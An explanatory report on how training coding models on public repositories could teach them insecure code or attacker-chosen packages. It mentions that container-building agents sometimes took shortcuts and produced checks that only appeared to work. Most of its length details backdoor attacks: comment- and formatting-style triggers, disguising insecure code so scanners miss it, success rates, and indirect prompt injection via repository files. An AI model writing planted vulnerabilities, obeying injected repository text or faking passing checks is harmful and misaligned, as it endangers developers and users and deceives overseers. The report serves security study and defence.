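# How training on public code repositories could teach coding models insecure habits and attacker-controlled packages

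## How coding models learn from public repositories

A coding model is a large language model that writes and edits software. Some coding models complete lines as a programmer types, while others work as agents that open files, run commands and change a whole project with little supervision. Both kinds learn much of their skill from public repositories, the project folders that programmers share on sites such as GitHub. A repository holds source code, tests (small programs that check whether the code works as intended) and a record of how the code developed. That record includes commits (saved changes), issues (bug reports or feature requests) and pull requests (proposed changes, which a maintainer may accept, or "merge").

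Anyone can publish a repository. That openness made coding models possible, but it also raises the question of whether someone who controls some of the repositories could teach a model to write insecure code or install software that the attacker controls. The answer depends largely on how the material gets into the model, which happens at more than one point.

### Three stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses the most data. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one, across trillions of tokens of text, and code is treated like any other text. If most programs in the training data open a network connection in a certain way, the model will tend to open it that way too. Nothing in the procedure marks whether code is good or careless.

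The full version of Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, an open dataset of source code, holds one snapshot each of 224 million GitHub repositories. The cleaned version for training has 173 million repositories and about 4.9 trillion tokens, according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. No one reads through that much code, so programs filter it. *UltraData-Code* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this process for a collection that began with about 192 million public repositories. A first screening by file path, encoding and content left roughly 7.8 billion files from 85 million repositories. Cleaning rules then removed passwords and personal details and rejected files that looked machine-generated or compressed. After near-copies were removed, 3.98 billion files remained.

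Nearly all of this sorting is based on form, so a tidy file with a serious security hole would pass most of these rules as easily as a secure one. Tu and colleagues score code quality at a later step, but that score mostly reflects how well the code is presented. Hugging Face warns users that The Stack v3 may contain malicious code.

Fine-tuning comes next and uses far less data, chosen far more carefully. The model learns to imitate examples of the work it will have to do. For an agent, the usual example is a trajectory, a record of each file opened, command run and edit made during one attempt at a task. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes fine-tuning on trajectories that the team had validated by running the steps. Running code mainly shows whether it works, not whether it is secure, but the team also filtered a separate set of answers to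 open-ended coding questions for both security and correctness.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks without an example to copy. Each attempt, called a rollout, is scored, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. When an automatic check such as a test suite determines the score, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Public repositories supply many of the tasks. The Qwen Team took pull requests that had resolved an issue and split each one into the broken code, the fix and the tests. An agent then built a container, which isolates software from the rest of the machine, where running the tests could distinguish the broken code from the fixed code. A training environment consists of a repository snapshot in a container, a problem statement and tests. The known correct change is called the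 reference fix. The team also created roughly 800,000 more tasks by planting bugs in existing projects, building on task collections that other research groups had published.

These stages overlap, and the same public projects often supply both pretraining data and training tasks. Many developers now insert a "midtraining" stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) describe a recipe for it from the chip company NVIDIA in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*. About 41 per cent of their mixture consists of merged pull requests with the surrounding code and discussion, drawn from a pool of 12.1 million. Whole repositories make up another 20 per cent and agent trajectories 10 per cent. The rest includes commit histories, build logs and some of the original pretraining data. They save the best trajectories for fine-tuning and use the remainder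 in midtraining. The Qwen Team also has a midtraining stage, and its pipeline uses pull requests both as text to predict and as raw material for rewarded tasks.

### Poisoning, backdoors and habits

Data poisoning means placing material in a model's training data in order to change what the model does. The US standards agency NIST uses much the same definition in its guide to attacks on machine learning, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The guide requires only that the attacker control some part of the data, and it includes code-suggestion models that propose insecure code among the possible results. A student who uploads a sloppy homework project is not poisoning the data, even if a model learns the same sloppy habits, because the student did not intend to change the model.

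An attacker might plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, called the trigger, is present. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, which makes the backdoor hard to find. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a multi-year US intelligence research programme on the subject, note that backdoors lie dormant through ordinary testing. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, survey attacks in which the trigger is a topic or a language rather than a strange string of characters, and they suggest thinking of a trigger as a kind of condition.

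In a classic backdoor attack, the attacker types the trigger, for instance to get past a filter. But the user of a coding assistant is the victim, who has no reason to type the attacker's trigger. Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2025) point out in *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* that the trigger therefore has to be something that already occurs in the victim's own files. A backdoor in a coding model can thus target one group of developers without affecting anyone else's suggestions.

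A poisoned model might instead pick up a general habit that needs no trigger. For example, a model that sometimes leaves out a security check, but only in projects that use one company's internal library, has a backdoor. A model that leaves the check out slightly more often than before in every kind of project has a general habit. Li and colleagues make the same distinction for fine-tuning, between trigger backdoors and "drift", a shift in behaviour across a broad range of inputs, and they add that a single attack can produce both. Different tests find the two. Measuring how often a model writes insecure code has a fair chance of revealing the habit if the shift is large enough to stand out from the errors the model makes anyway, but it can miss the backdoor entirely.

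Models can also learn insecure habits without an attacker. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop weaknesses of their own by learning false shortcuts from their data, and they call these weaknesses "natural" trojans. Public code contains many insecure examples that nobody planted. Insecure output alone is therefore not evidence that someone poisoned the model.

Prompt injection differs from poisoning, though both can start from the same public repository. Suppose an agent opens a project's introductory file and finds a sentence telling AI assistants to disregard the user's request. The model may follow that sentence because, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. The NIST guide calls the attack indirect prompt injection when the malicious text is in a document or web page the model reads rather than in the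 user's message. The sentence affects the model only while it is in the model's context, so it has no effect in a new session on a different project. Poisoning, by contrast, changes the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so it can affect people who have never seen the malicious file. Li and colleagues exclude prompt-only attacks from their survey for this reason.

### Weakened checks and dependencies

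The insecure habits are mostly small omissions. For example, when a program fetches exchange rates from a bank's server, the server first presents a certificate that identifies it, and the program verifies that a trusted authority issued the certificate and that it belongs to the bank. Most networking libraries let programmers switch this verification off, and programmers do so, often to get past an error message during development. The program still runs and the exchange rates look right, but it would now also accept data from an impostor on the network, and a test that checks only the exchange rates would not reveal this.

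This weakness is CWE-295, improper certificate validation, in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public numbered list of types of software weakness. Researchers often use its labels to state which flaw they tried to provoke. Rubel and colleagues, for example, use CWE-22, path traversal, in which an attacker can make a program that should serve files from one folder return files from elsewhere.

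The other kind of harm comes through dependencies, the existing packages a program relies on. Very little software is written from scratch. A programmer who wants to draw a chart in Python, for example, will normally install a charting package and call its functions. The programmer, or an agent, gives the package's name to an installation tool, which downloads the files from a package registry, a public service such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. The package's code then runs on the machine, usually with the same permissions as the program that uses it, and some packages run code during installation. This is not a problem with a well-kept package, but whoever controls the package behind a name decides what code is installed.

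A careful reviewer could spot a missing certificate check in code that a model writes. An unfamiliar package name is harder to judge because it may look ordinary. Any malicious code would be in the package registry, where it can change after the model has finished training.

### Who could act at each stage

Four kinds of people have some control over what a coding model sees or runs.

| Who | What they control | Where it can enter |
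|---|---|---|
| Repository owner | The code, tests and history of their own project | Pretraining and midtraining text; tasks that developers build from the project |
| Contributor | Changes they propose to someone else's project | The same places, once a maintainer accepts the change |
| Publisher of datasets or training environments | Ready-made code collections, trajectories, tasks and containers | Any stage that reuses them, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning included |
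| Package publisher | The code behind a name in a registry | Containers in which agents practise; later, the machines of the model's users |

The owner of a public repository is the easiest attacker to imagine, and the evidence for this kind of attack is also the most direct. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who controlled only a small share of public pretraining text. They found that a planted behaviour could survive clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in models of up to 4 billion parameters. They limited the attacker in this way partly because they believe developers usually curate the data for later stages privately.

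That assumption holds less well for coding agents than for chatbots. The Qwen Team took its reinforcement learning tasks from public pull requests and from open datasets that other groups had assembled, and NVIDIA's midtraining included some trajectories from an outside partner. A publisher of datasets or environments therefore belongs on the list, although none of this suggests that anyone tampered with the material. Reese and colleagues argue more broadly that no single organisation can realistically vet all the public data and third-party models it builds on.

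Unlike a repository's owner, a contributor needs a maintainer to accept their changes. How much protection this gives depends on the maintainer, and a reviewer who would catch a broken feature may well miss a subtle security flaw.

Package publishers can do harm without access to the training data, because a model that already names their package will send users to it. They might also play a role during training, since agents in reinforcement learning often install packages. The Qwen Team considered cutting off network access to stop its models from looking up the known fixes, but blocked certain commands instead, partly because agents install packages. However, the fact that a package runs inside a training container does not establish that it changes what the model learns.

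The central question is whether an attacker could teach a model to weaken security checks or to install packages that the attacker controls. Experiments on weakened checks have poisoned the text that code-completion models learn to continue, and Rubel and colleagues build on several of these experiments. Far less work has tested poisoning the rewarded tasks or the signal that decides the reward. Much of the research on packages concerns package names that models invent without anyone having tampered with their training. Attackers can exploit those names, but their existence does not show that an attacker can teach a model a name of the attacker's choosing.

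## Poisoning attacks on code-completion models

Research on poisoned coding models began in 2020, when these models mostly completed the line a programmer was typing. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker could change a model's suggestions in security-sensitive code by adding files to the public code it was trained on. In 2023 and 2024, other groups made the attack harder to detect, on models that are tiny by current standards. An attack published in 2026 works on a model with 32 billion parameters, but it requires the attacker to train and publish the model, which is far more control than a repository owner has.

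### Steering a choice between encryption modes

Schuster and colleagues tried to make a completion tool suggest three insecure choices. The first was ECB, the simplest of the modes that a program usually has to name when it encrypts data with a common library. ECB encrypts each block of data separately, so identical blocks come out identical and patterns in the data stay visible. The other two were SSLv3, an outdated protocol for secure connections, and a setting that makes the password behind an encryption key too quick to guess.

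The experiments covered two levels of attacker access. In data poisoning, the attacker can only add files to repositories in the training set. In model poisoning, the attacker further trains a finished model on chosen files, perhaps after gaining control of a server in the supply chain. An ordinary repository owner could carry out only data poisoning. The two attacks gave quite different results.

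The experiments used two kinds of completion model, both trained on 2,800 popular Python repositories. One was based on Pythia, a recurrent network that Microsoft had built into its Visual Studio editor. The other, with a little over 100 million parameters, was based on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Each attack added at least 800 files to the training data. Attacks on the GPT-2 model that targeted a single repository added 6,000, half of which showed the secure choice. The paper does not give the share of the training data that these files made up.

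To measure the attack's success, Schuster and colleagues inserted lines that call for a security choice into real code files and counted how often the model's top suggestion was the insecure option. Data poisoning of GPT-2 raised that rate from 0 to 100 per cent for ECB, from 2.2 to 90.5 per cent for SSLv3, and from 0.6 to 77.4 per cent for the weak password setting. Pythia was more resistant, with SSLv3 reaching 39.5 per cent and ECB staying at 0.

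The 100 per cent figure is less dramatic than it looks, because the attacker only had to reorder a short list that already included ECB, the insecure option. A separate program had narrowed the suggestions to those that fit the code, and the clean GPT-2 model listed ECB among its top five in every test file.

Every choice of encryption mode was a trigger in that experiment, so there is no success rate without the trigger. Schuster and colleagues also tried to confine the effect to one victim's repository, using features that identify its files. With data poisoning, ECB became the top suggestion in 49.5 per cent of the target's files and 22.0 per cent of other files, up from zero in both. When the attacker could train the model directly, the figures were 73.6 and 0.3 per cent. An attacker who controlled only repositories would therefore also affect many files outside the target, giving other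 users a chance to notice.

Data poisoning did not reduce general accuracy. The correct completion was among GPT-2's top five suggestions 92.6 to 92.9 per cent of the time, compared with 92.7 per cent before the attack. But accuracy fell on other settings in the affected libraries, a drop that a general benchmark would barely show. The average share of correct top suggestions fell from 60 to 50 per cent for encryption and from 41 to 29 per cent for secure connections.

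Schuster and colleagues then tested defences that try to detect poisoned files from their effect on the model's internal activity. They gave the defender samples of the attacker's own files, which is a large advantage. Even so, for the ECB attack on GPT-2, activation clustering flagged 86 per cent of the poisoned files and 81 per cent of the clean ones, so removing every flagged file would discard most of the training set.

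Fine-pruning worked better. It removes the parts of the network least active on clean data, then retrains the model on code the defender trusts. ECB fell from 100 per cent to zero as GPT-2's top suggestion, while the model's top-five accuracy fell from 92.6 to 90.5 per cent. Pythia lost about seven points of accuracy. The method also assumes that the developer has clean, representative code, and the difficulty of finding such code is much of the problem.

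### Insecure code that the training files do not show

The poisoned files of 2020 contained the insecure choice as visible, working code, so scanning was a sensible defence. Static analysis tools come with rules for recognising known weaknesses, need little compute to scan large collections, and can be used without knowing that an attack is under way. Deleting the flagged files also removes insecure code that careless programmers wrote.

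Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) confirmed this in *TROJANPUZZLE* before trying to get around it. They recreated the earlier attack with cross-site scripting (CWE-79), a weakness in which a website displays a visitor's input without making it safe first. An existing public rule for Semgrep, a widely used scanner, found every poisoned file.

The first variation, Covert, moved the insecure code into comments and similar text that never runs. Scanners mostly ignore such text, but a language model still learns from it. A developer who knew which insecure code to look for could still find it with a plain text search. The second variation, TrojanPuzzle, therefore left the most recognisable part of the insecure code out of the poisoned samples. The attack succeeds only if the model fills the gap using something in the victim's file.

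In both variations, the attacker owns a repository whose files end up in a fine-tuning set, and does not need to know how the model is built. Aghakhani and colleagues used the 350-million and 2.7-billion-parameter versions of CodeGen, a family of open models from Salesforce. In the main experiment, they fine-tuned the smaller model on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 (0.2 per cent) were poisoned.

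For each of four weaknesses, the researchers took 40 real files that the model had not seen and cut them off just before the secure code. An attack succeeded on a file if at least one of ten suggestions contained the planted weakness. Averaged over the four weaknesses and three passes through the training data, the success rate was 41.88 per cent for openly insecure samples, 41.25 per cent for Covert and 20.42 per cent for TrojanPuzzle. Hiding the code in comments therefore barely lowered the success rate, while leaving part of it out roughly halved it.

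Counting an attack as successful if at least one of ten suggestions is insecure is a generous standard, since many programmers look only at the first. There is again no separate rate without a trigger, because the programming task itself was the trigger. The nearest comparison is the model before fine-tuning. Within ten suggestions, it never produced the insecure code for two of the four weaknesses, but it did so on 12.5 per cent of files for path traversal and 2.5 per cent for SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query. The average across all four is just under 4 per cent.

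Adding clean data did little to weaken the attacks. When Aghakhani and colleagues doubled the fine-tuning set and kept the same 160 poisoned files, TrojanPuzzle's rate fell only from 20.42 to 20.0 per cent. When they tripled the set for path traversal, the best result stayed at 55 per cent. They attribute this to large models memorising rare examples. The bigger CodeGen model was about as vulnerable, at 18.54 per cent.

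Other results were less favourable to the attacker. Success on path traversal dropped from 52.5 per cent after two passes through the data to 17.5 per cent after ten, although the poisoned files were present in every pass. Cross-site scripting was the hardest weakness to plant. Its insecure code occurred only seven times in the 18,310 repositories the team collected, compared with 504 times for path traversal. Aghakhani and colleagues suspect that a model more readily learns to suggest insecure code it has already been trained on. If so, insecure code that developers wrote by accident makes deliberate poisoning easier.

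Whether poisoning hurt ordinary performance depended on the model's size and the baseline. After three passes over the fine-tuning data, the poisoned 350-million-parameter models solved an average of 14.63 per cent of HumanEval's 164 small programming problems within fifty tries. The model before fine-tuning scored about the same, but one fine-tuned on clean data solved 17.68 per cent. Among the 2.7-billion-parameter models, the poisoned ones outscored the one fine-tuned on clean data. These differences amount to a handful of problems.

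Fine-pruning, tested only on path traversal, reduced TrojanPuzzle's rate from 55 to 25 per cent after ten rounds of retraining. Aghakhani and colleagues also tested it with ten poisoned files among the 10,000 supposedly trusted files used for retraining. The rate was still 55 per cent after three rounds, compared with 37.5 per cent with clean files, but the gap had closed by the tenth round.

The conference reviewers, whose comments appear with the paper, thought the low success rate made the attack less practical. They also objected that the attack does not work for every weakness, because the missing part has to come from the victim's file. Aghakhani and colleagues conceded both points.

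### Code that scanners do not recognise

Even if poisoned files get past a scanner, the model writes out the insecure code in full when it suggests it, so a scanner in the programmer's editor can still flag it. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed the CodeBreaker attack, described in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, to evade both scans. They used GPT-4 to rewrite the insecure code so that it behaved the same way but no longer resembled code the scanners would flag.

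The attacker again owns repositories, and the developer scans both the training files and the model's suggestions. The set-up copied the main TrojanPuzzle experiment, with the 350-million-parameter CodeGen model and 160 poisoned files among 80,000. Yan and colleagues improved on the earlier measurements by testing each file both with and without the trigger. They asked for ten suggestions each time, or 400 per condition, and counted every suggestion that contained working insecure code of the planted kind.

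One of Yan and colleagues' three test cases was a disabled certificate check (CWE-295). With a distinctive comment as the trigger, the version of CodeBreaker built to pass static analysis produced the insecure code in 34.8 per cent of suggestions, averaged over three passes through the data. Without the comment, it did so in two of 1,200 suggestions. A version built to get past GPT-4 as well produced it in 32.1 per cent of suggestions with the trigger and none without it. These counts cover only the planted code, so other suggestions may also have skipped the certificate check. Ordinary programmers sometimes turn it off too. In the pool from which the team drew its clean files, the check was off in 471 of the 4,124 files that made this kind of request.

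The attack was much weaker when the trigger was a common line of code. Yan and colleagues replaced the comment with the line that loads the networking library, which nearly every program of this type contains. The static-analysis version then succeeded in no more than 8 per cent of suggestions. They estimate that over 700 clean files in the fine-tuning set contained the same line, followed by normal code, and that these outweighed the 160 poisoned files. An attacker who wants a trigger that occurs naturally in many victims' files must therefore overcome the effect of the clean training files that also contain it.

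In another case, the planted code made a server accept connections from every network, including ones it should ignore. The trigger, a common library line, hardly mattered, so the result was closer to a general habit than to a backdoor. After the first pass, the model gave the insecure suggestion 232 times out of 400 with the trigger and 203 times without it.

Yan and colleagues also reran the older attacks under the same conditions, using the version of TrojanPuzzle that preceded its January 2024 revision. No attack performed best in every case. With a comment as the trigger, TrojanPuzzle produced 148 insecure suggestions out of 400 in the certificate case after three passes, slightly more than CodeBreaker's 137, but only 9 in the server case, compared with CodeBreaker's 211. More importantly, scanners or GPT-4 caught all the insecure suggestions from the older attacks but missed CodeBreaker's.

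That result holds more strongly for some scanners than for others. Yan and colleagues disguised 15 weaknesses and tested them on five static analysis tools. They had developed the disguises against three of the tools, so the other two, SonarCloud and CodeQL, are the fairer test. SonarCloud missed between 94 and 100 per cent of the disguised samples, depending on the weakness. CodeQL, which analyses how data moves through a program, missed as few as 62 per cent for one weakness, 98 per cent for the certificate check, and all of them for several others.

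Scanning training files works well for removing accidental insecure code, because scanner rules describe how a mistake usually looks and careless programmers tend to make the same mistake in the same way. But insecure code with the same effect can take many forms, and rule writers cannot list them all.

Language models depend less on how code looks, so Yan and colleagues also tested them as reviewers. Of 30 weaknesses disguised to evade GPT-4, Llama 3 missed 29 and Gemini Advanced missed 25. These models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of what a current model would catch. False alarms may be a longer-lasting problem. GPT-4 flagged all 20 harmless snippets that used one common programming feature and 13 of 20 that used another, and a filter that rejects so much legitimate code is hard to apply to millions of files.

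The attack did not harm ordinary performance. In the certificate case, the poisoned model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts unseen code, was 2.86 after three passes, compared with 2.88 for a model fine-tuned on clean data. In the cross-site scripting case, Yan and colleagues found no drop in HumanEval scores. Activation clustering failed much as it had in 2020, flagging 85 per cent of clean samples.

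In further experiments on cross-site scripting, between 20.5 and 26 per cent of suggestions from a model of 2.7 billion parameters were insecure after three passes, not far below the smaller model's rate. Halving the poisoned share to 0.1 per cent weakened two of the three versions of CodeBreaker, and their combined average rate of insecure suggestions after three passes fell from 33 to 16.4 per cent. But dilution made little difference in the TrojanPuzzle experiments, so it remains unclear whether the number of poisoned files matters more than their share.

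Yan and colleagues also asked ten programmers, six of them with security experience, to complete a task with the poisoned model. Nine accepted at least one of two insecure pieces of code unchanged, and the tenth made small changes that didn't fix the flaws. The sample is too small to estimate how often this happens, but the result supports the assumption behind all these attacks that people often accept working code without checking it for security.

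### Coding style as the trigger

Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *Poison with Style*, dealt with the trigger problem by using code formatting as the trigger. Many teams use a program that automatically adjusts spacing and line breaks to a house style, and 68 per cent of the most popular Python projects the researchers reviewed require contributors to follow a set style. The style runs through the whole file, so nobody has to type the trigger or would find it odd.

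Tran and colleagues assume an attacker who downloads an open model, fine-tunes it to write insecure code when the programmer's file has a certain style, and publishes it as a secure coding assistant. Instead of poisoning a repository, this attacker controls the whole training process. Tran and colleagues poisoned half of the samples in the stage that taught the insecure behaviour, compared with 0.2 per cent in the CodeGen experiments.

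The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters. On real code relevant to CWE-20, improper input validation, the poisoned model wrote vulnerable code for 90.9 per cent of prompts in the trigger style and 5.8 per cent of prompts without it. The original model's rate was 3.4 per cent. Code counted as vulnerable if CodeQL flagged it. The model got only one attempt per prompt, which is a much stricter test than counting an attack as successful if at least one of ten suggestions is vulnerable.

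With the trigger, rates for the other weaknesses on real code varied widely: 95.2 per cent for cross-site scripting, 80.9 per cent for command injection, 64.8 per cent for path traversal and 35.3 per cent for SQL injection. Without it, none exceeded 9.5 per cent. Because the prompts without the trigger had no consistent formatting, the experiment does not show how the model would treat code formatted in other popular styles.

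The poisoned models were noticeably worse at ordinary programming. The detailed results show larger losses than the abstract's figure of below 5 per cent. The CWE-20 model's score fell from 85.4 to 80.0 per cent on HumanEval and from 90.5 to 83.6 per cent on MBPP, another set of short programming problems. The model poisoned for SQL injection dropped to 73.8 per cent on HumanEval. Someone who compared the published model with the original could notice the drop, although the cause would not be obvious.

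On code generated for the study, the CWE-20 rate was 94.9 per cent whether or not the model was asked to write secure code. Tran and colleagues tested several other defences on a poisoned 7-billion-parameter model. Further fine-tuning on secure code left the CWE-20 rate at about 98 per cent but lowered the SQL injection rate from 72.4 to 60.2 per cent. BEEAR, which trains a model to resist suspected backdoors, brought the CWE-20 rate to 93.4 per cent and the SQL injection rate to 57.8 per cent.

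Fine-tuning on secure code in several styles lowered the CWE-20 rate with the trigger from 97.6 to 88.6 per cent, but raised the rate without it from 2.8 to 20.5 per cent. The defence made the vulnerability less dependent on the trigger, which is worse for most users but makes the problem easier to detect.

People who download this model never see its training files, so they can't scan them, but they can scan the code it writes. CodeShield, a scanner from Meta, missed all the vulnerable code for three weaknesses and caught about 74 per cent of it for command injection. CodeQL must have flagged every insecure completion in the study, because the study counted an attack as successful only when CodeQL flagged the result. Poison with Style hides the trigger well, but unlike CodeBreaker it does not hide the insecure code from a good scanner.

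Two preliminary experiments come closer to a repository owner's situation, and both produced poor results for the attacker. In one, Tran and colleagues searched six million public files for vulnerable code and fine-tuned a model on what they found. On real code, the CWE-20 rate rose from 3.4 to 38.2 per cent, but the cross-site scripting rate reached only 2.3 per cent, and they report no results for two other weaknesses. They blame the small number and poor quality of the examples.

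In the other experiment, they mixed the poisoned samples with about 100,000 samples of ordinary code and trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the mixture. The poisoning had no effect, although it made up roughly 8 per cent of the training samples. For CWE-20, the rates were within a hundredth of a point of the original model's.

That is surprising given the CodeGen experiments, in which 0.2 per cent was enough. Tran and colleagues think the clean samples outweighed the poisoned ones. But they fine-tuned only a small set of added parameters, and scores that match so exactly suggest that the training barely changed the model's behaviour. The result is a reason to doubt that the older success rates apply to newer models, but it is not good evidence that newer models are safe.

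The table sets out one main result from each study. The success rates count different things and do not form a ranking.

| | Schuster and colleagues | Aghakhani and colleagues | Yan and colleagues | Tran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Files in training repositories | Files in the fine-tuning set | Files in the fine-tuning set | Trains and publishes the model |
| Model | GPT-2, over 100 million parameters | CodeGen, 350 million | CodeGen, 350 million | Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion |
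| Poisoned data | 6,000 files, half of them secure examples; no share given | 0.2% of files | 0.2% of files | Half of the samples in the poisoning stage |
| Case | ECB encryption, aimed at one repository | TrojanPuzzle, average of four weaknesses | Certificate check switched off, comment as trigger | CWE-20 on real code |
| Success means | Insecure option ranked first | At least one insecure suggestion in ten | Share of all suggestions | Share of single completions flagged by CodeQL |
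| With the trigger | 49.5% | 20.42% | 34.8% | 90.9% |
| Without the trigger | 22.0% | No figure; the task is the cue | 0.2% | 5.8% |
| Before the attack | 0% | Just under 4% | No figure | 3.4% |
| Ordinary performance | Top-five accuracy unchanged at about 93% | HumanEval, fifty tries: 14.6%, against 17.7% with clean data | Perplexity 2.86, against 2.88 with clean data | HumanEval 80.0%, down from 85.4% |

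### From completing code to acting as an agent

All four attacks exploit models' tendency to imitate their training data, and coding agents still learn by imitation in pretraining and fine-tuning. An agent also reads far more of a project than a completion tool does, including configuration files and documentation, so it has more chances to encounter a cue in the victim's files.

Running the code would not necessarily expose the problem. Yan and colleagues examined the planted code that their models produced in the certificate case and found that 88.6 to 96.1 per cent of it worked fully, depending on the version of the attack. Programmers may now be reviewing a finished change across a dozen files, where they could miss a line they might have questioned as a single suggestion.

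The success rates themselves do not apply to coding agents. A completion tool offers a few lines, whereas an agent may write a security-sensitive passage several times, search the documentation or run a scanner on its own work, and each step could introduce the flaw or remove it. None of the four studies tested a model on this kind of multi-step task.

Scale is another gap. The attacks that assume only repository access used models of at most 2.7 billion parameters, and in the CodeGen experiments the poison was introduced during fine-tuning on at most 240,000 files, far fewer than production models learn from. Hu and colleagues' experiments with poisoned pretraining text address part of that gap, but the older studies cannot, because their models had no later training stage in which the planted behaviour might fade.

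The studies also contain little about packages. Aghakhani and colleagues mention, but did not test, an attack in which a cloud company poisons a model so that it recommends the company's own libraries over a competitor's. They point out that static analysis might not help here, since the suggested code need not contain any weakness.

The largest difference is that reinforcement learning rewards agents for results. In the completion experiments, a poisoned file was an example to copy, and no one checked whether the copied code worked. If a project's tests ignore security, an insecure solution and a secure one can earn the same reward, in which case training favors neither. Whether an attacker could make training favor the insecure solution depends on the tests and tasks, which the completion experiments did not include.

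## How a repository becomes a rewarded training task

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a coding model for passing tests that a project's developers wrote for their own purposes. People outside the training team therefore supply much of both the task and the grading criteria.

Suppose a small Python library serves files from one folder. It rejects any file name with two dots in a row, because two dots can mean "go up a folder" and let a visitor read files elsewhere on the machine (path traversal, CWE-22). A user opens an issue because the library also rejects a harmless file called "report..final.pdf". A contributor proposes a more exact check and a test for the harmless file, and a maintainer merges the change.

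### Choosing a past change

Developers of training tasks look for changes like this one in bulk. For *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) collected about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues, from more than 30,000 mainly Python repositories with permissive licences. They kept those that a maintainer had merged and that resolved a single issue whose description was longer than ten characters. Each pull request also had to change one to 15 files and include both code and tests. About 153,400 candidates remained.

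These rules mostly ensure that a program can grade the task. Only the maintainer who merged the change is certain to have looked at it, and they were deciding whether it suited the project, not whether a model should learn from it.

In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) work in the opposite direction, by breaking working projects. They started from the 5,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI, removed those with fewer than 1,000 stars (GitHub's measure of popularity) and excluded 12 projects that a standard benchmark uses. In the final 128 repositories, language models rewrote functions badly or undid old pull requests, and a simpler program deleted conditions and swapped operators. This produced 50,137 tasks, including 2,277 from the data-analysis library pandas, for about $1,360. A language model also wrote the bug reports.

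In SWE-rebench the reference fix is the change that the maintainer merged, while in SWE-smith it is the code from before the bug was added. Either kind of fix can therefore still contain a weakness that was already in the project. That matters less in reinforcement learning than in fine-tuning, because in reinforcement learning the model does not copy the reference fix, and developers use it mainly to confirm that the tests work.

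Other collections mix their sources. *R2E-Gym* (2025) also relies on synthetic tasks, and Yang and colleagues count 4,600 from ten repositories in one subset. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the phone maker Xiaomi combined GitHub pull requests with requests from its own employees, tasks derived from existing code, other groups' public collections and data licensed from vendors. If an issue described the intended change in too little detail, a language model wrote a fuller description from the reference fix, with instructions not to reveal the solution.

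### Building the container

The tests will run only if the right versions of the project and its dependencies are installed, and installation instructions for old software are often wrong or missing. Badertdinov and colleagues had a language model read each project's introductory file and set-up files and produce up to three sets of instructions. If an installation failed, the model used the error messages to revise the instructions. This worked for at least one task in 31 per cent of repositories.

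The files that the model read and the packages that it installed both come from outsiders. The setup passes if the installation succeeds and the tests run. Badertdinov and colleagues then record the exact version of every dependency, so that anyone who rebuilds the container gets the same software. This keeps the results consistent but does not show whether a recorded package is safe.

Yang and colleagues gave an agent up to 100 steps to install each project. One of the researchers then checked the installation instructions it produced and confirmed that more than 80 per cent of the existing tests passed. This took about seven minutes per repository, and the whole dataset needed about 20 hours of human work.

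Larger developers have handed most of this work to agents. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, the agents that built containers sometimes took shortcuts and produced checks that only appeared to work. The Qwen Team filtered these out automatically, trained a dedicated model to build better containers, and used another agent to remove ambiguous tasks and badly matched tests.

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how DeepSeek's agents build containers on the same system that later runs the training. An internal platform checks the quality of the results. The agents that build a container and the agents that later practise in it use separate accounts, and DeepSeek deletes leftover build data that might contain the answer. One unit of the system starts about three million sandboxes, or isolated environments, on a typical day, far too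 many for people to inspect.

### Finding the tests that decide the reward

The pull request in the example changed one source file and one test file. Badertdinov and colleagues separate the two and run the new tests on the code before and after the fix. They keep the task if at least one test fails before the fix, every such test passes after it, and no test that passed before now fails. In the example, the test that requests "report..final.pdf" fails on the old code and passes on the new. Tests that request ordinary files pass both times. No test requests a file outside the folder, so the safeguard goes untested, but the task still meets all three conditions. In total, 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories met these conditions.

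Xiaomi repeats the check eight times and requires the same result each time, which removes tests that pass or fail at random. The remaining tests can still be narrow. The procedure shows that they can distinguish the broken code from one known fix, but it gives little evidence of how they would perform on a different fix.

Developers have used language models to look for this kind of gap. Badertdinov and colleagues trained one on human ratings of a smaller benchmark. It was 67 per cent accurate at judging whether tests accurately verify the intended fix, on a sample where always giving the more common answer would have scored 56 per cent. It was 79 per cent accurate at judging whether an issue is clear enough, no better than always giving the more common answer. The dataset includes the model's labels with the tasks, and users decide whether to filter by them.

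*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a more thorough judge, an agent that explores the repository and runs commands before deciding. Given worked examples and the reference fix, it scored 91 per cent at judging whether instructions were clear and 81 per cent at judging whether the tests matched them. These scores account for both missed cases and false alarms. Training on the tasks the agent approved improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same.

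*MiMo-V2.6* describes a different kind of audit, in which a coding agent attempts each task four times and a second agent compares each submission with its test results. If a submission passes but looks wrong, the task goes back for review. This could expose the missing test in the example if at least one of the four attempts removed the safeguard and the second agent noticed.

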